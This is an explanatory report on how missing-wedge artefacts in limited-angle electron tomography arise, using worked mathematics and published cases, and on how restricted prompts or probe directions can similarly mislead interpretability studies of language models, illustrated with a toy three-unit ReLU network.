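# Missing-wedge artefacts in tomography as a model for interpreting neural networks from limited probes

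## How does tomography work, and what do interpretability researchers measure?

Tomography is a family of methods for reconstructing the interior of an object from projection images taken at different viewing angles. Hospital CT scanners do this with X-rays. Electron tomography does it inside a transmission electron microscope, for objects as small as a virus or a thin slice of a single cell. The microscopist tilts the specimen step by step and records an image at each tilt, and a computer combines the images into a three-dimensional volume. The microscope cannot reach every tilt angle, so the images lack some information about the object. This distorts the reconstruction in well-understood ways that depend on which angles are missing.

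Interpretability research has a problem that looks similar. It studies neural networks, usually large language models, to find out what they have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but they have to infer what the numbers mean from how the network responds to a limited set of inputs. If those inputs leave out a whole class of cases, their conclusions may also be systematically wrong. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the two problems, and whether the comparison holds depends on the details of both.

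### Projections and waves

An electron microscope image is approximately a projection: a sum of the specimen's density along the path of the beam. Förster (2022), in *Subtomogram analysis*, traces this to the short wavelength of high-energy electrons, which gives the microscope a large depth of focus, so that material at every depth contributes to the same flat image. In two dimensions, for an object with density f(x, y) and a beam running along the y axis, the projection is

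p(x) = ∫ f(x, y) dy

Each value of p is the total amount of material the beam met along the line at x, so it doesn't show where on that line the material lay. TU Delft's *Electron Tomography*, an online textbook chapter, illustrates this loss of information with a test image of a ring, a line and a dot, which stand for a microtubule in cross-section, a membrane and a protein complex. The ring and the dot make separate bumps in the projection at some tilt angles, but the bumps merge at others.

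A single projection therefore fits many different objects, and even two projections may fit more than one. *The advent of structural biology in situ by single particle cryo-electron tomography* (Galaz-Montoya and Ludtke, 2017) shows two differently shaped particles whose projections from two perpendicular directions are almost the same, so a third view is needed to tell them apart. The mathematician Johann Radon proved in 1917 that the complete, infinite set of projections determines the object, and electron microscopists rediscovered the principle in the 1960s.

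What each projection contributes is easiest to see after a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A wave here is a regular pattern of light and dark stripes. It has a direction (the one in which light and dark alternate), a fineness (how many stripes fit into a given length, also known as its spatial frequency), a strength and an offset. Coarse waves carry the overall shape of the object, and fine waves carry edges and small detail. One can lay all the waves out on a map, Fourier space, in which each wave sits in the direction of its alternation, at a distance from the centre that grows with its fineness. In symbols,

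F(u, v) = ∬ f(x, y) exp(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

where the pair (u, v) is the wave's position on the map and F(u, v) gives its strength and offset. The transform loses nothing: adding all the waves back together returns the original image.

The central slice theorem connects the two descriptions. It states that the Fourier transform of a projection equals a slice through the centre of the object's Fourier transform, at right angles to the beam. The proof in two dimensions takes one line. With the beam along y, transform the projection p(x):

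∫ p(x) exp(−2πiux) dx = ∬ f(x, y) exp(−2πi(ux + 0·y)) dx dy = F(u, 0)

The left-hand side is the transform of the projection, and the right-hand side is the object's transform along the line v = 0. We can rotate the axes to match the beam, so the same holds at any angle θ, where the projection gives F(ν cos θ, ν sin θ) for every spatial frequency ν. In *Digital Image Processing*, Bouman (2025) describes the transformed projections as F in polar coordinates.

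If a wave alternates along the beam, the beam passes through equal amounts of light and dark, which cancel in the sum. Only waves that stay constant along the beam remain, so a noiseless projection gives those waves exactly and contains no information about the others.

### Filling Fourier space

In three dimensions, each image gives a plane through the centre of Fourier space instead of a line. Tilting the specimen rotates that plane about the tilt axis, like a page turning about the spine of a book. A tilt series, the set of images of one specimen at successive tilt angles, therefore fills Fourier space slice by slice, and an inverse transform recovers the density.

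Back-projection is a common way to get the same result. The computer smears each image back through the volume along the direction of its beam and adds up the smears. The result is blurry because all the slices cross at the centre of Fourier space and so sample coarse waves much more densely than fine ones. The standard correction, filtered back-projection, first multiplies each wave by its spatial frequency.

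The electron beam damages the specimen, which limits how many images microscopists can take. Frozen biological specimens tolerate a total dose of roughly 100 electrons per square ångström, which must be divided among all the images in a series. In *Optimising the tilt-increment for in situ cryo-electron tomography*, Tuijtel, Majtner and colleagues (2026) tested how best to divide it. They imaged thin slices of cells of the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* at tilts from −60° to +60°, keeping the total dose nearly constant and varying the step between images from 1° to 10°. They then averaged many copies of the ribosome from each set. The 3° step gave the sharpest result, with detail down to 5.8 ångströms, compared with 7.0 for the 1° step, 7.7 for 2° and 9.2 for 10°.

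The step size determines the width of the gaps between neighbouring slices. For an object of thickness D and a step of Δθ radians, the finest detail the sampling supports is about D × Δθ, according to the Crowther criterion. Förster gives the example of a ribosome 25 nanometres across, for which a step of 2° (0.035 radians) allows detail of about 1 nanometre at best, and noise makes the real figure much worse. Smaller steps narrow these gaps but don't cover the angles beyond the ends of the range, so a thousand images between −60° and +60° would leave essentially the same region of Fourier space empty as forty do.

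### Why the tilting stops

A tilt series usually ends somewhere between 60° and 70°, partly for mechanical reasons. The specimen lies on a small grid in a holder, inside the narrow gap of the microscope's main lens. At steep angles, the holder has no room to tilt further or its frame blocks the beam.

The shape of the specimen, normally a flat slab, also limits the tilt range. If the slab has thickness t, a beam that crosses it at tilt θ travels a distance t/cos θ. At 60° the path is twice the thickness, at 70° nearly three times, and at 80° almost six times. At 90° the beam would have to run along the whole length of the slab. On a longer path more electrons scatter more than once, which blurs the image and adds noise. Galaz-Montoya and Ludtke put the practical limit near 65°. Images from steeper angles are often unusable, and including them can make the reconstruction worse. A tilt series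 does not always reach its planned range either. In the 1° series that Tuijtel and colleagues collected, many steep images were missing because safeguards in the acquisition software had stopped the series early.

Complete coverage requires only the 180° from −90° to +90°, because the view from behind is the mirror image of the view from in front. A series from −60° to +60° covers 120° and leaves a third of the angles unmeasured, while one from −70° to +70° leaves more than a fifth. The slices all turn about a single axis, so the same fractions apply to the volume of Fourier space. This agrees with Förster's estimate that about a third of the full structure goes unsampled.

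The unmeasured region is called the missing wedge because it has the shape of a wedge on either side of the tilt axis. It contains the waves that alternate mainly through the thickness of the slab, parallel to the beam when the specimen is untilted. Without them, features in the reconstruction stretch in that direction, among other effects. The software still has to fill the wedge with values, and Förster describes the usual choice, zero, which is an assumption about the object rather than a measurement.

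### What researchers read from a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a series of components that read from a shared vector and add their output to it. The activation at a given layer is then the encoded input plus everything earlier components have added. A researcher with access to the model can record any activation exactly and can also change it during the computation.

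Interpreting an activation is harder because a single entry in the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in the space of activations instead. A concept direction is one that they take to represent a concept, such as truth. If φ is the truth direction and h is the activation after the model has processed a statement, the dot product φ·h should be high for "Paris is in France" and low for "Paris is in Spain". The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that the model represents concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that works well for some concepts but has clear counterexamples for others.

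There is fairly good evidence that language models represent truth linearly. Several groups have found linear subspaces (sets of one or more directions) that separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) investigates how such a subspace could arise by reproducing one in a one-layer transformer. In the training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones, so telling them apart helped the network predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false.

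Researchers have several tools for finding or testing such a direction. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Given a few hundred statements labelled true or false, a linear probe learns a set of weights that serve as a candidate truth direction. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show the model uses it. The probe may also have found something that merely correlates with truth in the training examples.

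A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They commonly compute it by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, then add a multiple of the difference while the model is writing. If the answers become more truthful, the direction has some causal influence on them. Activation patching also intervenes on activations, but replaces them instead of adding to them. The researcher runs the model on one statement, swaps in a chosen activation from a run on another, and measures how much the output changes.

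Patching is also one of the main ways to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as answering "false" to a false statement. Researchers usually test components or connections on a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, and keep those that affect it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't choose a concept in advance. After training, they look at the texts on which each direction is most active and try to name what it represents. One direction may seem to represent whether a statement is true.

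With each of these tools, someone has to choose the texts on which to run the model.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Linear Artificial Tomography, a method for finding concept directions. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) calls it a foundational technique for reading a model's representations. To find a direction for truthfulness, the researcher puts each of a set of statements into a template that asks the model to consider how much truthfulness the statement contains and ends just before the answer. The researcher records the activation at the last token of each prompt, then pairs up the activations and subtracts one member of each pair from the other. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called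 the "reading vector". The dot product of this vector with the activation for a new statement serves as a truthfulness score.

Subtraction removes what two paired prompts have in common and leaves what differs between them. Zou and colleagues report that the method can do better when the prompts in a pair differ only in the target concept. If something else consistently differs along with the concept, subtraction will not remove it.

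The method needs little data, typically between 5 and 128 stimuli. Zou and colleagues tried it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across three LLaMA-2 chat models, standard evaluation gave an average accuracy of 32.3%. Choosing answers by the reading vector gave between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the stimuli. One of the stimulus sets consisted of five examples that a model had written.

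The name Linear Artificial Tomography comes from an analogy with brain scanning. Zou and colleagues liken the technique's three steps to neuroimaging, and the company Gray Swan's introduction to it, *Announcing RepE Chat* (2024), compares it to an MRI scan that shows which brain regions are active during a task. The analogy does not include the missing-wedge argument. The technique takes one set of contrasts and returns one direction. It has no tilt angles and does not rebuild an object from its projections. Its name is not evidence that its errors resemble those of a microscope.

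### Truth and negation

Research on the truth direction gives a reason to worry about which contrasts a probe is trained on. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, like the two about Paris above, may separate true from false almost perfectly. But Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that such probes fail on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Spain". In their account, truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, in which one direction tracks whether the statement is affirmative or negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from that result and examines how much of truth fits on a single direction.

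Adding more affirmative statements would not have exposed the failure, because none of them tested for it. The finding seemed to be about truth in general but covered only truth in affirmative sentences. When conclusions about a network rest on few prompts or few directions, they might only be incomplete, with the untested part left blank. Or the missing part might distort what the researchers believe they have measured, perhaps in a way that someone who knew which prompts were absent could predict. For a microscope with a limited tilt range, we can determine mathematically which of these happens.

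## What does a missing range of tilt angles do to the image?

A limited tilt range makes some surfaces vanish from the reconstruction and distorts the rest of the object in a predictable pattern.

### The image of a single point

Microscopists use z for the direction of the beam through the untilted specimen, y for the tilt axis, and x for the direction perpendicular to both. The beam ran along y in the two-dimensional formulas above, but here it runs along z. The missing wedge has the same shape in every cross-section perpendicular to the tilt axis, so it is enough to work in the x–z plane.

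Let a be the maximum tilt, so that the series runs from −a to +a, and let (u, w) be the position of a wave in Fourier space. The slices from the series then fill a region shaped like a bow tie around the u axis:

M(u, w) = 1 where |w| ≤ |u| tan a, and 0 elsewhere

Software that puts zeros in the wedge works with M × F instead of the object's full transform F. Multiplication in Fourier space is equivalent to convolution in the image, so the reconstruction is the true object with each point replaced by a copy of one fixed pattern, P. Each copy is scaled by the density at its point, and the copies add up. P is the inverse Fourier transform of M. Microscopists call it the point-spread function because it is the image the method would make of a single point.

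If the images record waves of unlimited fineness, we can calculate P exactly. Adding up the waves over w gives sin(2π|u|z tan a)/(πz), and adding up the result over u gives

P(x, z) = tan a / (π²(z² tan² a − x²))

The formula holds everywhere except at the centre, where a sharp spike remains. The spike has 2a/π of the point's true strength (with a in radians), which is two-thirds for a range of ±60°.

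Kováčik, Kerïeche and colleagues (2014), in *A simple Fourier filter for suppression of the missing wedge ray artefacts*, describe three artefacts, each corresponding to a part of this formula. Above and below the point, where |x| is smaller than |z| tan a, P is positive, so the point has a bright tail in both directions and features stretch along the beam. To the left and right P is negative, which produces the side minima, dark patches where the specimen looks emptier than the true background. At ±60° the formula gives a dark patch three times as deep as the bright tail is high at the same distance from the point. A faint structure beside a dense one can disappear into the dark patch.

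The third artefact is a pair of rays along the lines x = ±z tan a, where the fraction's denominator is zero. The rays form a faint cross centred on the point. Real images contain no waves finer than some limit, which keeps the rays' brightness finite, but the rays extend indefinitely. Their brightness falls as 1/distance from the point, while the rest of the pattern falls as 1/distance².

### Why the edge of the wedge makes rays

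The two lines of the cross run along the beam at the two extreme tilts. Before filtered back-projection smears an image back along the beam, it applies a filter that gives the bright peak of a point a dark margin on either side. Some way from the point, the dark margins of neighbouring smears cancel each bright smear. The image at each end of the series has a neighbour on only one side, so part of its smear survives as a bright line with a dark line next to it.

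Kováčik and colleagues explain the same effect with a theorem from optics. When light passes through an opening, each straight edge produces a line of light in the diffraction pattern at right angles to that edge. This is how the straight blades of a lens aperture produce the starburst around a street lamp in a photograph. In tomography, the opening is the measured region of Fourier space, and its straight edges are the slices from the highest tilts.

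A single ray is too faint to matter much, but a slice of a cell contains many dense points, and each produces its own cross. The gold beads that microscopists add as alignment markers produce especially strong crosses. The rays extend over much of the volume, where they can obscure real structures or be mistaken for them.

Since the rays come from the abrupt step between measured values and zeros, softening the step weakens them. Kováčik and colleagues multiply the waves near the edge of the measured region by weights that fall smoothly from 1 to about 0.2 at the highest tilts. They protect the coarsest waves, because weakening those would fade the overall shapes of objects. *How Strong Are Streak Artifacts in Limited Angle Computed Tomography?* (Nguyen, 2014) shows that if the weights fall to zero at the extreme tilts, and their first k − 1 derivatives are also zero there, the streaks become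 weaker by k orders. Each order makes the streaks smoother by roughly one derivative.

The filter adds no information. It leaves the zeros in the wedge and reduces the weight of the waves measured at the steepest tilts. Those waves carry much of what the series recorded about structure along z, so the filter makes the stretching worse. Kováčik and colleagues tested it on simulated volumes reconstructed from 121 images between −60° and +60°, at several noise levels. The empty background improved in every test, but the density values inside the objects became more accurate only when the noise was at least about as strong as the signal. In a real tomogram of the parasite *Trypanosoma brucei*, membranes that had looked broken in places became more continuous because the filter removed clutter that lay across them.

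### How far features stretch

The amount of stretching follows from the shape of the measured region. Suppose now that the images have a finest wave, so that the central spike becomes a small bright spot. Close to its peak, the brightness of the spot is approximately

P(x, z) / P(0, 0) ≈ 1 − 2π²(⟨u²⟩x² + ⟨w²⟩z²)

where ⟨u²⟩ and ⟨w²⟩ are the averages of u² and w² over the measured region, known as its second moments. Lines of equal brightness are ellipses whose height is √(⟨u²⟩/⟨w²⟩) times their width. A wave at angle θ from the u axis contributes to ⟨u²⟩ in proportion to cos²θ and to ⟨w²⟩ in proportion to sin²θ. Integrating both from −a to a gives the elongation factor

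e = √((a + sin a cos a) / (a − sin a cos a))

The formula gives 2.12 for a maximum tilt of 45°, 1.55 for 60° and 1.31 for 70°. With complete coverage (a = 90°), the sine-cosine terms are zero, so the spot is round. In *Progress towards a methodology for high throughput 3D reconstruction of soot nanoparticles*, Haffner-Staton, La Rocca and Fay (2018) credit the formula to Radermacher and Hoppe, who published it in 1980.

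The elongation factor of 1.55 applies to the bright core of a small spot, so dividing every height in a tomogram by it would be a mistake. Haffner-Staton and colleagues simulated a tilt series of a solid sphere between −60° and +60°, with added noise, and traced the sphere's outline by hand in the reconstruction. The outline was only 15% too long in the z direction.

They also reconstructed a real soot particle from different subsets of its images. Keeping 41 of the 121 images, spread over the full ±60°, changed the particle's measured volume by 1.5%. Cutting the range to ±40° left 81 images but changed the volume by 7.0%. Hand tracing alone could account for differences of about 5.5%, so the result agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that range matters more than the number of images. The comparison also doesn't measure the error of the ±60° reconstruction, because that reconstruction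 was the standard.

### Which boundaries survive

A sphere appears 15% too tall for a different reason than a point appears stretched, and that reason is what happens to edges. Beams that just graze an edge carry the clearest information about it. Salo (2019), in *Applications of Microlocal Analysis to Inverse Problems*, gives the example of a uniform disc of radius 1. A beam at distance s from the centre passes through a length 2√(1 − s²) of material. As the beam moves inwards from s = 1, this length rises from zero with infinite slope, so the projection has a sharp feature where the beam touches the disc. Where a beam crosses the edge at an angle, small shifts change this length only gradually.

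The central slice theorem leads to the same conclusion. The fine waves that make up an edge vary at right angles to the surface, so a projection contains them only if the beam runs along the surface.

Quinto turned this into a general principle for limited data in 1993. *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography* (2024) restates it as saying that a boundary should be easy to reconstruct if it is tangent to a line in the data, and difficult otherwise. Mathematicians call the first kind of boundary visible and the second invisible. The exact version concerns singularities, each a position paired with a direction. One tests for a singularity by cutting out a small neighbourhood of the position with a smooth mask and taking the Fourier transform of the piece. If the transform decays faster than any negative power of the spatial frequency in all directions near the chosen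 one, the object is smooth at that position in that direction. If no such mask gives this decay, the object has a singularity there. For a uniform object with a smooth surface, the singularities are the points of the surface, each paired with the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. A singularity is visible if its direction lies inside the measured range.

In a tilt series covering ±a, a surface is visible in the x–z cross-section if it slopes by more than 90° − a relative to the slab. At ±60°, any surface within 30° of horizontal is invisible. A vesicle, which is a small closed bubble of membrane, has steep sides that stay sharp. Its top and bottom each fade out over 60° of the 360° around the cross-section, so the continuous membrane looks like a pair of brackets.

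A false streak starts at each end of each bracket, where the membrane is tangent to the beam at one of the extreme tilts, and continues in a straight line along that beam. Hansen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *What Can You See with Computed Tomography?* with a solid disc and data from a 90° range of angles. The reconstruction contains only the upper-left and lower-right arcs of the disc's edge. Two horizontal and two vertical streaks touch the disc where these arcs end.

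This geometry may explain why the simulated sphere looked too tall. For a sphere of radius r, the streaks that leave its left and right sides meet above the centre at a height of r/sin a. At ±60° that is 1.155r. An outline that follows the streaks to their meeting point would make the sphere 15% too tall, the same excess that Haffner-Staton and colleagues measured. They traced the outline by eye through noise, so the agreement could be partly luck.

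| Maximum tilt | Elongation of a small spot | Surfaces that disappear | Height of a sphere if its outline follows the streaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.12 | within 45° of horizontal | 1.41 times the true height |
| 60° | 1.55 | within 30° of horizontal | 1.15 times |
| 70° | 1.31 | within 20° of horizontal | 1.06 times |

*Analyzing Reconstruction Artifacts from Arbitrary Incomplete X-ray CT Data* (Borg, Frikel and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that, in filtered back-projection, every false edge comes from the boundary of the data set. A sharp feature of the object that lies along a line at that boundary can produce a streak along the whole line. The boundary can also produce streaks or curves almost regardless of the object. A synchrotron scan of a piece of chalk, taken from 1,800 angles covering the full 180°, prompted the work. The reconstruction still contained strong streaks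 unrelated to the chalk, because the region of available data had a jagged edge. The theorem covers only sharp false features, not smooth errors such as the stretching of a soft blob.

### A unique answer that noise destroys

A calculation could recover the contents of the wedge from the measured region if the object had finite size and the images had no noise. The Fourier transform of such an object is an analytic function, so its values in any small region determine its values everywhere, much as the derivatives of a sine wave at one point determine the whole wave. Salo states the result for any smooth object of finite size and any range of angles, however narrow.

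The usual reconstruction, with zeros in the wedge, can therefore never be exactly right. An analytic function that is zero throughout a wedge is zero everywhere, so no object of finite size has such a transform. This is why the reconstruction contains endless rays. Of all the images that agree with the measured waves, the zero-filled one has the smallest total squared density, but there is no reason to think a cell is likely to have that property.

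Noise makes the exact answer useless in practice. For example, a patch of horizontal stripes might fade from its centre as a bell curve. Its waves then cluster in Fourier space around a point in the middle of the wedge and weaken rapidly away from it. With a tilt range of ±60°, if the standard deviation of the bell curve equals the width of one full stripe (a light band and a dark one), the strongest wave in the measured region has 0.7% of the peak amplitude in Fourier space. If the standard deviation equals two full stripes, the figure is about three billionths. Exact arithmetic on perfect data would still recover the patch, but in frozen specimens the noise in each image is commonly stronger than the signal.

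Salo describes the difficulty in terms of error bounds. For a well-behaved problem, halving the noise at least halves the largest possible error in the answer. Limited-angle tomography has no such bound, even with much more forgiving measures of error. It has only a logarithmic bound, which requires extra assumptions about the object. In the simplest form of such a bound, halving the error bound requires reducing the noise from one part in a thousand to one part in a million, and halving it again requires one part in a trillion.

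Hansen and colleagues show what this does inside a computer. Write the image as a list of numbers x, the measurements as a list b, and the projection process as a matrix A, so that Ax = b. The singular value decomposition splits A into separate channels. Channel i takes one pattern in the image, vᵢ, multiplies its strength by a number σᵢ and records it as one pattern in the data, uᵢ. To reconstruct the image, the software divides by the same numbers:

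x = Σ (uᵢ·b / σᵢ) vᵢ

Any noise in b is also divided by σᵢ. If σᵢ is one millionth, the noise in that channel is multiplied by a million. The simple remedy is to leave out the channels with small σᵢ. When Hansen and colleagues did this in their 90° example, the image showed edges at around 45° well but lost those at around −45° almost completely. Bubba, Ratti and Sebastiani (2025) also connect the extreme amplification of noise to the invisible boundaries in *Revisiting ΨDONet*, and note that the common practice is to add prior knowledge about the object.

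The null space is the set of changes to the object that leave every measurement the same. If h is in the null space, then Ah = 0, and no analysis of the data can distinguish x from x + h. The near-null space is the set of changes that affect the measurements so little that noise hides the effect. A better detector can shrink the near-null space by reducing the noise, but shrinking the null space requires a new kind of measurement.

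For objects of finite size and a continuous range of angles, the null space contains only zero, and the practical problem lies entirely in the near-null space. A real tilt series has a finite number of images, which does create a null space. Differentiating any smooth blob once along the beam direction of each image in turn gives a pattern in this null space. A derivative along a line sums to zero if the line starts and ends outside the blob, so the pattern sums to zero along every beam in every image, and the images don't record it. With 41 images, the pattern is a 41st derivative of the blob and consists mostly of very fine ripples. Assuming that the specimen has no such fine detail removes most of this ambiguity, but it doesn't remove the stripes in the wedge, because they can be coarse.

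### Membranes, filaments and a bacterial ring

Bui, Pigino and Ishikawa (2010), in *Three-dimensional structural analysis of eukaryotic flagella/cilia by electron cryo-tomography*, imaged the flagella of the alga *Chlamydomonas*, the thin whips it swims with. A flagellum is roughly a cylinder, with a membrane around a ring of nine pairs of microtubules. They tilted the sample from −60° to +60° in steps of 2°. In cross-section, the membrane appeared too strong where it ran vertically, along the beam, and vanished where it ran horizontally. These gaps are easy to recognise as artefacts because the membrane of a flagellum is known to go all the way round. The microtubule pairs had the same uneven contrast. Because each pair faces a different way, Bui and colleagues could remove it by averaging all nine.

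The distortion is harder to recognise when the true shape is unknown. Galaz-Montoya and Ludtke point out that it depends on how a feature is oriented relative to the wedge, and filaments are an extreme case. Suppose a long, straight filament lies flat in the slab along x, at right angles to the tilt axis. Tilting the specimen raises one end of the filament and lowers the other, so every image shows the same line. Except at the filament's two ends, the tilt series contains no information about its height in the slab or its vertical thickness. If the same filament lies along the tilt axis, each image shows it from a different side. Its cross-section then lacks only the information in the missing wedge, and with tilts limited to ±60°, a thin round filament looks about one and a half times as tall as it is wide.

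Galaz-Montoya, Shahmoradian and colleagues (2021), in *Cryo-electron tomography provides topological insights into mutant huntingtin exon 1*, faced this problem when measuring filaments of the protein fragment that causes Huntington's disease. They concluded that filament widths cannot be measured accurately in three dimensions from raw tomograms, so they used only horizontal slices, where the resolution is best. Most widths fell between about 5 and 16 nanometres, and some stretches were as thin as 2 nanometres. Two earlier tomography studies had treated similar filaments as uniform, one as cylinders 8 nanometres across and the other as 16 nanometres wide.

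A horizontal slice shows only one of a filament's two widths. The spread of widths that Galaz-Montoya and colleagues found could come from round filaments of many sizes or from flat slabs of a single size lying at different angles. They favoured slabs as the most common shape because an average of filament segments measured about 7 by 15 nanometres, though they think thinner filaments and broad sheets also occur. The horizontal slices were a sound way to avoid a known distortion, but they couldn't settle the shape without the averaging.

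The missing wedge became part of a scientific dispute about the protein FtsZ. When a bacterium divides, FtsZ filaments gather in a ring beneath the membrane where the cell will pinch in two. A closed ring could constrict the cell as its filaments slide past one another, but if the ring consists of scattered pieces, the force has to arise in some other way. A 2007 tomography study by Li, Trimble, Brun and Jensen had led to the view that the ring was made of scattered pieces, and fluorescence microscopy had shown rings of uneven brightness.

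Szwedziak, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Architecture of the ring formed by the tubulin homologue FtsZ*, argued that FtsZ forms a closed ring. They imaged dividing *Caulobacter crescentus* cells at tilts up to ±65° and found filaments about 15 nanometres from the inner membrane. In the images, the ring had gaps at the top and bottom of the cell. The cell membrane disappeared in the same places, so they attributed the gaps to the missing wedge. They detected rings in 20 of 28 cells. Of the other eight, three were too far into division and five gave poor images because of how the cell lay relative to the tilt axis.

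Their main argument is that real gaps would have to line up with the missing wedge in every tomogram by coincidence, since the cells lay in "entirely random orientations". But they also list "acquiring tomograms of cells parallel to the tilt axis" among the reasons for their success, and explain that such cells gave the most complete tomograms. These statements don't fit together well, because if the usable cells mostly lay along the tilt axis, their orientations were not entirely random.

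The argument can still hold, because it requires only that the cells had rolled to random positions about their long axes. When a cell lies along the tilt axis, its ring stands upright in the x–z plane and the missing wedge always hides the top and bottom. If the cells had rolled randomly, a real gap would be equally likely to fall anywhere around the ring. A tilt range of ±65° hides about 28% of the ring, so the chance that one narrow gap per cell fell in the hidden part in all 20 cells is less than one in a hundred billion. But *C. crescentus* cells are curved, and curved cells may tend to settle on their sides. Szwedziak and colleagues do not report the roll of each cell. If most cells settled the same way, and the gaps had a fixed place relative to the curve, the coincidence would be much less surprising.

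Szwedziak and colleagues also enclosed purified FtsZ and FtsA, which anchors FtsZ to the membrane, in artificial vesicles. The contrast there was high enough to follow the filaments all the way around most of the rings. These rings were closed, and the vesicles narrowed where they formed. This makes a closed ring in cells more plausible, though the vesicles lacked the rest of the cell's division machinery. For living bacteria, they concluded only that the ring is "most likely continuous", and acknowledged that their cell data were too weak to trace individual filaments to their ends.

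Cells that lie across the tilt axis would provide a more direct check, because the filaments at the top and bottom of the ring would run parallel to the axis, the direction in which a tilt series preserves them best. But at steep tilts the beam passes through much more of such a cell, and Szwedziak and colleagues found that those images contained no useful information.

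## What corresponds to a tilt angle in a neural network?

A tilt angle is a choice about how to measure an object. An experiment on a language model involves at least three such choices: which prompts to run, which directions in activation space to test, and which outputs to observe. Each choice can leave something unmeasured, but the three concern different objects.

| What the researcher restricts | Object | Measurement | Null space |
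|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The function from inputs to outputs | Its values on the chosen prompts | Every function that is zero on those prompts |
| Activation directions | The cloud of activations that a set of prompts produces | The distribution of the cloud along each tested direction | Every rearrangement of the cloud that leaves those distributions the same |
| Outputs | The effect of an activation on everything the model computes from it | The effect on the observed outputs | Every change to the activation that leaves the observed outputs the same |

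Only the activation directions work exactly like tilt angles. Restricting the prompts has a different effect, which a very small network can illustrate.

### A network with three units

Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with three inputs and three such units:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₃)

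The input x₂ has no effect. The input x₃ could stand for a feature such as negation, which is zero in every affirmative sentence.

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the weights runs only inputs with x₃ = 0. The first two terms then both equal ReLU(x₁) and the third is zero, so the results fit a network with a single unit, 2 ReLU(x₁). From these inputs, the researcher can't tell the first two units apart or detect the third. At x = (1, 0, 3), the true output is 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, but the inferred network gives 2.

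More tests with x₃ = 0 would never expose the error. The null space contains x₃ multiplied by any function at all, since every such product is zero on the tested inputs. The feasible set, meaning all the explanations that fit the measurements, is therefore very large. It includes every network of the form

ReLU(x₁ + ax₃) + ReLU(x₁ + bx₃) + w ReLU(cx₃)

whatever the values of a, b, c and w. With w = 100 and the other weights correct, the output at (1, 0, 3) would be 304. The inferred network has a = b = c = 0, which makes it the counterpart of a tomographic reconstruction with zeros in the wedge.

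Similar ambiguities occur in larger networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that if a unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting performance on that data. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls units synchronized if they switch on for exactly the same data, as the first two units here do whenever x₃ = 0. It also shows that each linear dependence among a layer's activations frees one weight for every unit in the next layer. Here the dependence x₃ = 0 frees a, b and c.

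Zero is sometimes a reasonable guess for the free weights. Training often penalises large weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this pushes weights towards zero if the training data does not constrain them. But this applies only to directions missing from the training data. If the training data contained plenty of negated sentences and only the researcher's prompts lacked them, there is no reason to expect the weights on negation to be small.

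Trying other values of x₃ helps, but some values help more than others:

| Input | True output | 2 ReLU(x₁) | 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, −0.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| (1, 0, −3) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A test at x₃ = 0.5 reveals the invisible unit. The corrected description in the last column then fits the first three rows, but it still treats the merged units as one. They behave differently from a single unit only where x₃ is larger in magnitude than x₁, so small departures from the original tests would not separate them unless x₁ was even smaller in magnitude.

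### Slices and projections

The merging follows from a counterpart of the central slice theorem. The mathematics is standard, but this application to interpretability is this report's own derivation.

Take a function of two inputs, x and y, and suppose the researcher varies x but holds y at zero. The inverse Fourier transform writes f as a sum of waves:

f(x, y) = ∬ F(u, v) exp(2πi(ux + vy)) du dv

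Setting y = 0 gives

f(x, 0) = ∫ [∫ F(u, v) dv] exp(2πiux) du

The expression in square brackets is the Fourier transform of what the researcher measured, which is a slice of the function. For each u, it adds together the waves with every v, so it is a projection of the function's full transform. A microscope does the reverse. It projects the object by summing over y, which preserves F(u, 0), a slice of the object's transform, and removes every wave with nonzero v.

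The projections in a tilt series leave out the waves in the missing wedge, which stretches the image. Every wave contributes to a slice of a function, but some waves become indistinguishable. For example, cos 2π(x + y) and cos 2π(x − y) both become cos 2πx on the slice y = 0. When prompts are restricted, the merging of waves is therefore a more natural counterpart of the missing-wedge error than stretching.

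The same picture applies to the three-unit network. *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform* (Unser, 2022) describes a unit as a ridge, a function that varies along one direction and stays constant at right angles to it. All the waves in a ridge vary along that direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a single line through the centre. With x₁ and x₃ as the axes, the three units' lines run along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1). Setting x₃ = 0 moves every point on these lines straight onto the u axis. The first two lines then coincide, and the third collapses to the centre, where it contributes only the constant ReLU(0) = 0.

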